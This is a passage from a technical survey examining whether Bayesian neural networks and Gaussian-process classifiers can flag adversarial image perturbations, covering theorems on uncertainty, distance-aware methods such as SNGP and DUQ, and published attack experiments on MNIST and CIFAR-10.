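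For MC dropout, they prove that the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, provided that dropout is not applied to the inputs. Between two points on a line, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points, so a network that is certain at both clusters must also be certain everywhere on the line between them. For the mean-field approximation, they prove that the variance at an intermediate point is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. This result covers only certain lines, such as those through the origin, but they saw similar behaviour on randomly chosen lines.

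The reason is easiest to see for dropout. The output is a weighted sum of hidden units, and independent output weights $w_i$ give it a variance of

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\text{constant},$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$ and is linear in $x$. Each term is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other. Adding such curves together can't produce a hump in the middle. Correlations between the weights could, because they introduce negative terms that cancel the variance near the data and leave it elsewhere, but both approximations rule these correlations out.

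Foong and colleagues fitted networks with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points. HMC and the GP of the infinitely wide network gave almost identical results, with much more variance between the clusters than at them. The two approximations covered by the theorems were about as confident in the gap as at the data. Changing the prior or optimiser could not have fixed this, because the theorems cover every distribution of these two types. The theorems do not apply to networks with two hidden layers, which can represent any continuous variance function, but variational training often failed to find the good solutions. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the decades-old Laplace approximation, combined with a linearised network, captured uncertainty in the gap far better than mean-field inference.

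Gaps between clusters matter for adversarial inputs because an attack that turns a 3 into an 8 pushes the image away from one group of training images and possibly towards another. A classifier might have high predictive entropy somewhere in the gap, since its average logit has to change sign there. But if the logit varies little across samples, the samples all change sign in nearly the same place. Mutual information then stays low, and entropy is high only in a narrow band that an attacker can move the image past.

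### Distance between features

In the GPDNN, the kernel compares a network's features $h(x)$:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(x')\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The derivation still holds, but for distance between features. Bradshaw and colleagues saw entropy rise towards that of a uniform distribution under large perturbations, so the features in their experiments must have moved away from those of the training data, although the mathematics does not guarantee that they will.

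Suppose a network reads two pixels and keeps only the first as its feature, and the single training point from the earlier example is at (0, 0). An input at (0, 100) is a hundred units away but has the same feature, so the GP gives it the same probability as the training point, 0.84. Mapping distant inputs to the same feature in this way is called feature collapse. Real networks are prone to it because training rewards features that separate the classes and doesn't penalise discarding other information. Salvatore and colleagues adjusted static to fool an ordinary network, which suggests that feature collapse could be widespread but doesn't prove it, since a network can also give confident logits for features unlike those of any real photograph.

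To prevent collapse, Liu and colleagues require the network to preserve distances approximately:

$$L_1\|x-x'\|\ \le\ \|h(x)-h(x')\|\ \le\ L_2\|x-x'\|,\qquad 0<L_1<1<L_2.$$

This is called a bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower bound keeps different inputs from mapping to the same features. With $L_1=0.1$, an input 30 units from every training point is at least 3 units away in feature space, which was enough for a near-uniform prediction in the worked example. The upper bound prevents small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. This makes attacks harder, but it also limits how much the uncertainty can rise. With $L_2=1.5$, a perturbation of length 0.2 moves the features by at most 0.3, and the probability in the worked example drops only from 0.84 to 0.82.

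The method that Liu and colleagues propose is the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It uses residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, $h(x)=x+g(x)$. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer's weights can stretch any vector. If it ensures that $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the change in its input, with $c<1$, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\|x-x'\|\le\|h(x)-h(x')\|\le(1+c)\|x-x'\|.$$

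One block therefore can't map two different inputs to the same point. But the guarantee becomes looser over many blocks. With $c=0.5$, ten blocks could shrink a distance a thousandfold or stretch it nearly sixtyfold.

The lower bound must fail for some pairs of inputs, because any continuous function from the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to a few hundred features gives some different inputs the same features. The bound may still hold among natural images if they lie near a low-dimensional manifold, but adversarial images are supposed to leave that manifold, and the condition offers no such assurance for them. Liu and colleagues also want the distances to be meaningful, like the difference in meaning between two sentences, but the inequality for a residual block holds for plain Euclidean distance and can't by itself make that distance meaningful.

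SNGP puts an RBF Gaussian process on top of the features and approximates it with a finite set of random cosine features and a Laplace approximation, so it can compute the uncertainty in a single pass through the network. With finitely many cosines, the kernel between distant inputs is close to zero but not exactly zero, so predictions return to uniform only approximately. A longer paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), makes clear that the aim is sensitivity to distance, not a better approximation to the exact GP posterior. Liu and colleagues found SNGP competitive with ensembles at detecting out-of-domain inputs in tests on CIFAR images and chatbot requests. Those inputs were unfamiliar, but nobody had designed them to fool the model.

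Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), also relies on distance but does not use a GP. It gives each class a centroid in feature space and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest one. In the notation of *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), the score is $1-\max_c K^c(x)$, where the kernel value $K^c(x)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the features move away from the centroid of class $c$. An input far from all the centroids scores close to 1. To prevent collapse, DUQ is trained with a gradient penalty that keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input.

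The gradient penalty can be hard to train with. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), DUQ at first did not reach reasonable accuracy with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The experimenters suspected the penalty and replaced it with spectral normalization, and training then worked with careful tuning. A related method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), fits a normal distribution to each class's features and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. Like SNGP, it relies on spectral normalization and residual connections. According to *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, these make the feature map only approximately bi-Lipschitz.

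These methods remain in use, but their reliability varies. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Postels and colleagues that these uncertainty estimates are sensitive to architecture and training procedure. It also notes that a single deterministic network can't represent several competing explanations of the data. SNGP and DUQ use features from one training run, so if two very different functions fit the training images equally well, the uncertainty score doesn't reflect any disagreement between them about a new image.

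## Why a small perturbation need not count as far away

Gal and Smith prove that an idealised Bayesian neural network has no adversarial examples. In their theorem, the model is confident and correct near the training data and uncertain everywhere else. A slightly altered test image is usually as close to the training data as the original, so the theorem gives little reason to expect high entropy on it.

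### The Gal-Smith theorem

Under the theorem's definition, an input is adversarial in either of two cases. In the first, it lies far from the training data and the model still classifies it with high probability. In the second, it differs by a small perturbation from an input that the model classifies confidently, and the model confidently gives it a different class. A wrong label with low confidence doesn't count in either case, so a model can avoid adversarial examples by being uncertain, without classifying the inputs correctly.

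The proof is for two classes. Write $p$ for the averaged probability of class 1, and call a prediction confident if $p$ is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$. Gal and Smith suggest a threshold of $\tau=0.1$. They make four assumptions:

1. No training input carries both labels.
2. The model's output changes continuously with the input.
3. Every network in the posterior gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1 on each training input. It does the same on every transformed copy whose label the transformation leaves unchanged, such as a slightly shifted photograph.
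4. Outside certain balls around these inputs, the mutual information exceeds $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\tau$ and $1-\tau$.

If every network gives a training input of class 1 a probability of 1, so does their average, $p$. Because $p$ is continuous, it stays above $1-\tau$ in a ball of some radius $\delta$ around that input. Similarly, $p$ stays below $\tau$ in a ball around each training input of class 0. Inside a ball, the model therefore confidently predicts the training input's label. Outside all the balls, the predictive entropy is at least as large as the mutual information, so it exceeds $H(\tau)$, and $p$ must lie between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. Every input gets either the label of a nearby training input or a low-confidence prediction, so Gal and Smith conclude that no input can be adversarial.

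A perturbation could still move an input from a ball of one class into a ball of the other. The second part of the definition seems to cover this case. In the proof, the new label counts as correct because the altered input lies next to a training example of the new class. This is reasonable as long as the classes are far apart.

Gal and Smith point out that they haven't proved that such a network exists. The proof depends mainly on the fourth assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. No continuous model can satisfy this assumption as literally stated, because $p$ is still at least $1-\tau$ at the edge of a class 1 ball, so the entropy there, and therefore the mutual information, is at most $H(\tau)$. The assumption is also stricter than the proof needs. With $\tau=0.1$ it requires a mutual information above 0.33, while the Gaussian process with a prior variance of 1 reaches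 only 0.19 far from its data, where its prediction is an even split. Requiring a predictive entropy of at least $H(\tau)$ outside the balls instead would remove both problems and leave the proof intact.

Real datasets and networks break the other assumptions too. Ambiguous labels are a minor problem, because Gal and Smith say that the proof can be adapted to them. A softmax with finite logits never outputs exactly 1, but it can get very close. Invariance is a harder problem, because nobody can list all the transformations that leave a photograph's label unchanged. Gal and Smith argue that a model with zero expected error must have learned these invariances "almost everywhere", and they cite accuracy above 99% on MNIST as evidence that real networks come near this. But "almost everywhere" still allows exceptions, and attackers search for them.

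Gal and Smith also require uncertainty to rise "fast enough" outside the balls. They acknowledge that with some kernels, a Gaussian process's uncertainty rises too slowly or not at all. They used HMC on small networks to see how close a real posterior comes to the ideal.

### Length scales and perturbation sizes

The theorem doesn't specify how large the balls are. If they are too small to contain new test images, the model rejects ordinary inputs, but balls large enough to contain those images will probably also contain slightly altered copies of them.

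The following figures are calculated from the RBF kernel formula, not taken from experiments. Suppose a test image lies one length scale from the nearest training image, so the kernel value between them is 0.61. An attacker adds a perturbation a tenth of a length scale long. The kernel value between the test image and its altered copy is $e^{-0.005}=0.995$, so the model treats them as nearly the same input. Even if the perturbation points directly away from the training image, the altered copy's kernel value with that image falls only to 0.55. In the earlier example with a single training point, the probability of the correct class would drop from 0.68 to 0.66.

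More training points don't change the picture much. In Gaussian process regression with an RBF kernel and a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance $v$ at an input $x$ and an altered copy $x'$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{v(x')}\ \le\ \sqrt{v(x)}+\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}.$$

The last term is the prior standard deviation of $f(x')-f(x)$, which training data can only reduce. With a kernel value of 0.995, this term equals 0.1, so the model's standard deviation can rise by at most a tenth of its prior value in any direction of attack. The change in the posterior mean has no such fixed limit. If the training data make the mean steep, an attacker can push it across the decision boundary while the uncertainty hardly changes.

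A shorter length scale would make the uncertainty rise sooner, but it would also make the model reject clean images. For the same perturbation to span a full length scale, the length scale would have to be ten times shorter. The clean test image would then be ten length scales from its nearest training image, with a kernel value of about $2\times10^{-22}$, and the model would be guessing even without an attack.

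To apply this to images, we need the Euclidean length of a perturbation, because the RBF kernel uses Euclidean distance while most attacks limit the largest change to any pixel. Changing each of $n$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ gives a length of $\epsilon\sqrt n$, which is how the lengths in the table are calculated. The gaps between classes come from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which measured how far each training image is from the nearest one with a different label.

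| Dataset | Pixel values | Limit per pixel | Greatest Euclidean length | Smallest gap between classes (largest-pixel distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.737 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.212 |

Actual MNIST attacks are usually shorter than this maximum, because most pixels in a digit image are black and can't get any darker.

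Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the gap between classes is about seven times the perturbation size that Yang and colleagues treat as typical, which is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. They prove that if a whole data distribution is separated like this, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and immune to any perturbation up to half the gap. A confident, correct label is therefore possible in principle for these altered images, and is better than answering "I don't know". The data did need a little cleaning, because a set of house-number photographs contained a duplicated image with conflicting labels, which violates Gal and Smith's first assumption.

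These gaps can't be compared directly with the Euclidean lengths. Two images that differ only in one pixel, by 0.737, are 0.737 apart in Euclidean distance, which is less than any of the perturbation lengths in the table. A large gap between classes also doesn't mean that each image is close to others of its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the largest difference in any pixel between two images of the same class was 1.0, the maximum possible, on all five datasets measured. A rule that copied the label of the nearest training image made many errors even on clean test images.

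Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, compared two classes at a time under Euclidean distance, using 2,000 training images from each. If an attacker can alter one image from each class until the two are identical, every classifier must get at least one wrong. Matching as many such pairs as possible gives a minimum error rate for each perturbation length. An attacker needed much longer perturbations on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reduce the best possible accuracy to chance. On MNIST, the standard method of training on attacked images stopped converging when perturbations could exceed 3.8.

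An MNIST perturbation of 0.3 per pixel can have a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, which is long enough that it could plausibly move a digit into a region where an RBF model is uncertain. The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation of 8/255 is short compared with the distance between classes, so a rise in entropy on MNIST at 0.3 per pixel is weak evidence that entropy will also rise on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Even on MNIST, the predicted label may change long before that. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary convolutional network to an error rate of 0.7% and found its nearest errors at an average Euclidean distance of 1.3. Spread evenly over the image, that distance is a change of less than 0.05 per pixel.

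### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Gilmer and colleagues found adversarial examples on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space, where the task is to decide which sphere a point lies on. Their network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it with PGD, rescaling the point to its original radius after each step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its true class.

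The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair were 1.25 apart. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes that in high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt2$ apart, so most pairs are further apart than the closest pair. An adversarial point on the sphere is therefore typically about as far from the training data as an ordinary test point is. With a length scale of 1.25, the RBF kernel is 0.61 between the closest pair and 0.99 between a test point and an error 0.18 away, so a model that relies on distance can't accept the test point while rejecting the error.

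A simple classifier shows how a highly accurate model can have errors so close to typical points. Suppose it reads only half of the coordinates and measures their combined length, which is about 0.71 for a typical inner point and 0.92 for a typical outer one. A threshold of 0.81 is almost always right. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows how to fool such a model by taking a typical outer point, shrinking the coordinates the model reads until their length is 0.80, and stretching the ignored ones until the total radius is 1.3 again. The point moves by only 0.16 and stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now puts it on the inner one.

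Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every model. If a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. In 500 dimensions this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. Cutting the errors a hundred-thousandfold only slightly more than doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this dataset no characteristic will identify adversarial points as tampered with, because nearly all errors are close to some correctly classified point. They are more cautious about images. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was 6.59 away on average, so real networks could be much further from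 their errors than they are.

Gal and Smith reply that the network lacks an invariance that the data have. Rotating a point around the centre doesn't change its class, so a rotation-invariant model needs only one training point from each sphere to learn the label of every other point. They work out what idealised models with and without this invariance would do:

| Idealised model | On the spheres | Far from the spheres |
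|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Can have adversarial examples | Can be confident |
| Rotation-invariant ordinary network | Correct everywhere | Can be confident |
| BNN without rotation invariance | Uncertain except at its training points | Uncertain |
| Rotation-invariant BNN | Correct everywhere | Uncertain |

The reply is sound for the spheres, but it depends on the rotation invariance. The ordinary rotation-invariant network already classifies every point on both spheres correctly, and being Bayesian helps only away from them. Without the invariance, the idealised BNN avoids adversarial examples by rejecting nearly all valid inputs. We don't know all the invariances for photographs, so the argument doesn't show how to build a model for them that has both good coverage and no adversarial examples.

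In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) tested how a Bayesian model behaves when it has to learn the symmetry from limited data. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 points, using the squares of the 500 coordinates as inputs, which made its decision boundary an ellipsoid. Their attack could move any distance from its starting point as long as it stayed on the correct sphere. They compared several ways of choosing or averaging the weights, including Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of sampling methods that HMC belongs to.

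| Method | Average probability of the true class on clean points | Probability of the wrong class at the worst point found | The same for a fresh ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| MCMC with a prior suited to the symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

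With MCMC, the worst point still got the wrong label, but only by a narrow margin, and its entropy was 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes. The Bayesian argument predicts this. Many different ellipsoids fit 1,000 points, and a point that exploits the errors of one will often fall on the correct side of another. Disagreement between samples can therefore depend on the direction of a move as well as its length, which the RBF calculation doesn't account for. When Bekasov and Murray drew a second set of samples from the posterior, the average probability of the wrong class at the same point fell to 0.205, so the attack had partly exploited the particular samples it was given.

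Averaging over models is not enough by itself. The bootstrap ensemble, whose members each train on a random resample of the data, was almost as confidently wrong as the single fit, and a newly trained ensemble also misclassified the adversarial points. The Laplace approximation was too wide and gave even clean points probabilities near 50%. The best result came from a prior that allowed all the weights to share a non-zero mean, which makes nearly spherical boundaries more likely. Bekasov and Murray chose this prior because they knew the symmetry of the problem.

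This is good evidence that a nearly exact posterior can be uncertain about adversarial points on the manifold, but the model was tiny and its squared features suited the task exactly. Bekasov and Murray also had trouble searching for the worst point. They started with a substitute objective because the gradients vanished, and they reduced the step size for the sampled models because the search was unstable. A better attack might find points where the MCMC model gives the wrong class a probability above 0.558.

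### Gradients that cancel across the posterior

Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that BNNs resist attacks for a reason that doesn't depend on high uncertainty. In the limit of unlimited training data and very large networks, every fully trained network has zero loss on the whole data manifold. Moving along the manifold therefore doesn't change the loss, so any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold.

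The next step uses symmetry. Training data say nothing about how the function should change in directions that leave the manifold. For each network whose loss has gradient $g$ in such a direction, another network agrees with it on the manifold and has gradient $-g$. Both fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they get equal weight in the posterior. The gradients cancel, and the average is

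$$\mathbb E_{p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)}\big[\nabla_x J(\omega,x,y)\big]=0$$

at almost every point on the manifold. FGSM follows the sign of this average, so in the limit it has no direction to follow.

For example, suppose two networks have logits $5+10t$ and $5-10t$ for the correct class, where $t$ is the distance from the manifold in some direction.

| Distance $t$ | First network | Second network | Average probability of the correct class | Predictive entropy |
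|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.503 | 0.69 |

At $t=0$ the two loss gradients are equal and opposite, so their average is zero. A step of 0.1 leaves the average prediction correct and confident, with an entropy of only 0.06. The attack fails because the gradients cancel, which does not require the model's uncertainty to rise. Entropy rises further out in this example because the two slopes are steep. With logits of $5+t$ and $5-t$ the gradients would still cancel, but the entropy at $t=1$ would be only 0.06. The theorem fixes the average gradient on the manifold but does not determine the entropy off it. Carbone and colleagues write that uncertainty at individual points doesn't appear relevant in the limit, although it might still indicate robustness when data are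 finite.

The theorem also doesn't cover all attacks. It applies on the manifold, but PGD often begins with a random step that takes the image off it. In the example, an attacker who starts at $t=0.5$ finds a clear slope, because the average probability of the correct class falls as $t$ grows. Attacks that only query the model's outputs don't need gradients. The guarantee also requires samples from the true posterior, and Carbone and colleagues know of no rigorous way to tell how close a finite network is to the limit.

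The limit itself poses another difficulty. The usual classification loss is never negative, so if it is differentiable and equals zero at some input, its gradient there is zero in every direction, even for a single network. Cancellation across the posterior therefore matters only when the loss is close to zero but not exactly zero. Small gradients don't guarantee safety then, because FGSM uses only their signs. Carbone and colleagues make the same point about signs. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, they found that the averaged gradients came close to zero with about 100 posterior samples, and reported that FGSM and PGD mostly did no better than random perturbations. Feng and colleagues later corrected the attack results.

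## Experiments with Gaussian-process models

In 2017 Bradshaw and colleagues found that their GPDNN, a convolutional network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, became more uncertain as adversarial perturbations grew. With large perturbations its entropy approached that of a uniform guess. But they made those images with a one-step attack on a different network, so they never searched for images on which the GPDNN would be confidently wrong. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) ran that kind of search against a plain GP classifier in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, and it nearly always succeeded.

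### How the GPDNN makes a prediction

The GPDNN for MNIST puts its GP on top of a small convolutional network. The GP has an RBF kernel and one latent function for each class. To reduce computation, it compares new images with 100 inducing points, which are reference positions in feature space that summarise the training set.

The last step, the robustmax, gives probability $1-\beta$ to the class with the highest latent score and splits $\beta$ evenly among the other nine. Since the scores are uncertain, the model averages over them. If $\pi_c$ is the posterior probability that class $c$ has the highest score, the prediction is

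$$p(y=c\mid x)=(1-\beta)\,\pi_c+\frac{\beta}{9}\,(1-\pi_c).$$

Entropy is high only when the posterior is uncertain about which latent function is largest. With $\beta=0.001$, every class gets a probability of at least about 0.00011, so the log likelihood of a single image can't fall below −9.1. A softmax has no such floor, which accounts for part of the GPDNN's advantage in log likelihood.

On clean MNIST digits, the GPDNN was 99.3% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the same small network with a softmax. Bradshaw and colleagues also trained a deeper ordinary network, which reached 99.6%, to compare the GP with a more routine improvement.

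### One-step attacks on MNIST

When Bradshaw and colleagues attacked each model with FGSM examples made against it, the GPDNN's error rate rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's. They suspected that FGSM was failing to find the GPDNN's adversarial examples. FGSM computes a direction once and moves the input along it in a straight line, which works well if the model is nearly linear. A GP's surface is curved, and the direction that lowers the probability of the right class fastest may not lead to any other class.

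A small calculation shows how FGSM can move an input away from the decision boundary. Suppose one training point of class A lies at 0 on a line and one of class B at 3, and the model uses an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. The decision boundary is at 1.5. FGSM moves an input at −0.5 to the left, away from both points, because the latent score of class A falls in that direction. A step of 2 takes the input to −2.5, where the model still gives class A a probability of 51%, and a larger step to the left would not change the label either. A step of 2 to the right would have reached the boundary. An experimenter who tried only FGSM would see a correct label and rising entropy, and might conclude that the model was robust.

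Bradshaw and colleagues therefore also tested the GPDNN on FGSM images made against the ordinary small network. The GPDNN made more errors on these than on FGSM images made against itself. Attacks usually work best on the model they were made for, so this result is fairly strong evidence that FGSM had failed to find the GPDNN's weak points.

On the transferred images, the GPDNN had a lower error rate and a better log likelihood than the small network, but the comparison is unfair because the small network was the attack's target. The deeper ordinary network, which wasn't the target either, did about as well as the GPDNN on both measures. The only evidence here in favor of the Gaussian process is therefore the GPDNN's entropy, which rose far more quickly than the ordinary networks' did and approached the uniform value of 2.30 at large perturbations.

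The curve is weak evidence about attackers, though. An FGSM image with a large $\epsilon$ is a digit covered in speckle, and the direction of the change was computed using another model, so for the GPDNN the image is closer to a corrupted image than to an attack. The curve also doesn't show whether entropy rises before or after the label changes on any particular image.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

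The Carlini-Wagner attack can change direction as it proceeds, so curvature hinders it less. It works on logits, which a GPDNN doesn't have, so Bradshaw and colleagues calculated the logit differences that a softmax would have needed to produce the robustmax probabilities. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, using a larger base network for CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
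| Failed attacks on the ordinary network | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attacks on the GPDNN | 381 | 207 |
| Extra Euclidean distance needed for the GPDNN | 0.529 (pixels from −1 to 1) | 0.071 (pixels from 0 to 1) |
| Average log likelihood of successful attacks, ordinary network | −0.72 | −0.79 |
| Average log likelihood of successful attacks, GPDNN | −0.83 | −0.94 |

A failure means only that the search found no image that fooled the model; one may still exist. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that they left the attack at its default settings. The robustmax may also have hindered the search. If one class has the highest score in practically every posterior sample, the converted logit difference is at its maximum of 9.1, and small changes to the image barely change it. The search would then have almost no gradient to follow, however close the boundary was.

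The successful attacks are more informative about uncertainty. A log likelihood of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of 44% for the true class. The predicted class must have at least as much, which leaves at most 13% for the other eight, so the entropy can't exceed about 1.25. For comparison, a tie between two classes has a log likelihood of −0.69, and a uniform guess has −2.30. On these images, the GPDNN typically split most of its probability between two digits, much as the ordinary network did, and was far from a uniform guess.

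This follows from the attack's stopping rule, which leaves any classifier close to a tie. An attacker who continued past that point could look for a more confident error, but Bradshaw and colleagues didn't test how confident the GPDNN could become. The near-tie does show that the attack hadn't moved these images far enough in feature space for the GP to revert to its prior.

The attacks also transferred poorly. The GPDNN misclassified only 0.9% of the Carlini-Wagner digits made against the small network, and its average log likelihood on them was −0.06. The model classified these digits accurately, so there was no reason to expect its entropy to rise.

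### Small perturbations on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, FGSM did work against the GPDNN. Bradshaw and colleagues excluded every image that any of their models misclassified before the attack, and used step sizes starting from about one brightness level out of 256. They found both the ordinary network and the GPDNN "very fragile" at these sizes, though the GPDNN's error rate rose less and its entropy rose more. They suggest that the classes in this harder dataset may not form separate clusters in feature space, so a step away from one class more easily lands in another.

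In one of their illustrations, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the ordinary network on a photograph of a deer with a change of Euclidean length 0.04. Fooling the GPDNN took a change of 0.08, which is twice as large but still invisible. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, it comes to about a third of one brightness level per value.

The GPDNN had trouble on clean CIFAR-10 images too. Its error rate was slightly lower than the ordinary network's (22.3% against 23.1%), but its average log likelihood was worse (−1.61 against −1.24). Bradshaw and colleagues attributed this to test images that it misclassified with high confidence. They improved the average to −1.09 by learning $\beta$, which settled at around 0.04. This raises the lowest possible log likelihood for an image from −9.1 to −5.4, which reduces the penalty for confident errors but doesn't make the GP any better at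 identifying which images it misclassifies.

### Unfamiliar digits

Bradshaw and colleagues also tested their MNIST-trained models, without further training, on three other sets of digits. The first set has 900 digits that one of the experimenters drew in roughly the MNIST style. Semeion has 1,593 handwritten digits, some of which reach the edge of the image. The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) are photographs, which the researchers shrank and converted to greyscale. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and average log likelihood.

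| Test set | Small network | GPDNN on small network | Deeper network | GPDNN on deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly drawn digits | 78%, −1.13 | 83%, −0.82 | 89%, −0.46 | 87%, −0.86 |
| Semeion | 25%, −9.61 | 32%, −2.84 | 45%, −4.84 | 32%, −3.46 |
| SVHN | 30%, −4.69 | 28%, −2.15 | 37%, −2.84 | 23%, −2.60 |

On Semeion, the small network scored −9.61, which is lower than a GPDNN could score even if it were certain and wrong about every image. The GPDNN scored −2.84 with 32% accuracy. With the same accuracy but complete confidence in every prediction, it would lose 9.1 on each error and average −6.2. So about half of the improvement comes from the floor on its score and slightly better accuracy, without any uncertainty. The rest, from −6.2 to −2.84, must come from the GP spreading its probability across classes.

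The floor can't explain the result on SVHN. A fully confident GPDNN with 28% accuracy would average −6.6, well below the ordinary network's −4.69, but the actual GPDNN scored −2.15. This is the best evidence in the study that a GP layer makes a network less confident on unfamiliar images. Because each confident error contributes −9.1, an average of −2.15 means that at most 24% of the images can be such errors. The corresponding limit on Semeion is 31%, which would still be a lot of confident errors for a model meant to be uncertain on unfamiliar images.

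Adding the GP helped less with the deeper network, where it also cut accuracy on Semeion from 45% to 32% and worsened the log likelihood on the newly drawn digits. These images were unfamiliar to the model, but nobody had optimised them against it.

### Gaussian processes without a neural network

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, tested two kinds of GP that compare inputs without using a convolutional network. One is a GP classifier with an RBF kernel on the raw features. The other is a latent-variable model, in which a GP compresses each input to a few coordinates without using the labels, and a support vector machine (a classifier that maximizes the gap between two classes) then classifies the result. The four two-class tasks were telling 1s from 9s, telling 3s from 8s, detecting spam and detecting malware.

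They attacked the GP classifier directly with a version of FGSM that follows the gradient of its latent mean. They also set a simple rule that rejects any input whose latent mean or variance falls outside the range covering 95% of clean inputs. For 1s and 9s, the label and the uncertainty changed at different perturbation sizes.

| Perturbation per pixel | Accuracy of the GP classifier | Inputs rejected |
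|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | over 90% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 32.0% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 82.2% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 100% |

An accuracy of 51% is about what you would get if the attack had fooled every digit it could. As Grosse and colleagues write it out, the attack always pushes the latent score upwards, which would fool the digits of one class and make the model more confident about the other. At 0.2 per pixel, the model misclassified 49% of the images and the rule rejected 32%. Even if the rule rejected only misclassified images, it missed more than a third of the successful attacks. At 0.4 the rule caught everything, but an attacker has no reason to change the images that much.

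The rule did much worse on two of the other tasks. On malware, the average size of the latent score fell from 0.31 on clean files to practically zero under the largest attack. The GP had gone back to its prior, as expected with an RBF kernel, but the rule rejected 0% of the attacked files. Presumably enough clean files also had scores near zero for that value to look normal. On 3s and 8s, the scores were around $10^{-8}$ before any attack. The model must have given every clean digit a probability of almost exactly 50%, although it labelled 94% of them correctly, so its entropy was already near the maximum and couldn't be used to detect attacks.

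Grosse and colleagues found that the Euclidean version of the Carlini-Wagner attack got past the rule on every task where they tried it. They made these examples against ordinary networks, some of which they had trained to imitate the latent-variable model. (They also call the imitations GPDNNs, but the imitations are unrelated to Bradshaw and colleagues' model.) On the examples made against the imitations, the GP classifier's accuracy was 57% on 1s and 9s, 53% on 3s and 8s, and 62% on spam. The rule rejected none of these examples but did reject 8.9% of clean 1s and 9s and 8.1% of clean emails, so against these attacks it was worse than having no rule.

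Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because the RBF kernel measures Euclidean distance and the attack looks for the smallest change by that same measure. The attack therefore finds the misclassification that changes the kernel values least, and a small change can't raise the variance by much. Grosse and colleagues leave open whether a kernel built on another distance would resist better, and such a kernel might just be vulnerable to a different attack.

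The latent-variable model stayed more accurate, but its variance was even less useful as a warning. On Carlini-Wagner digits crafted against an imitation of the model, its accuracy fell to 55%, yet its variance was 0.0081, compared with 0.0083 on clean 1s and 9s.

### Attacking the label and the uncertainty together

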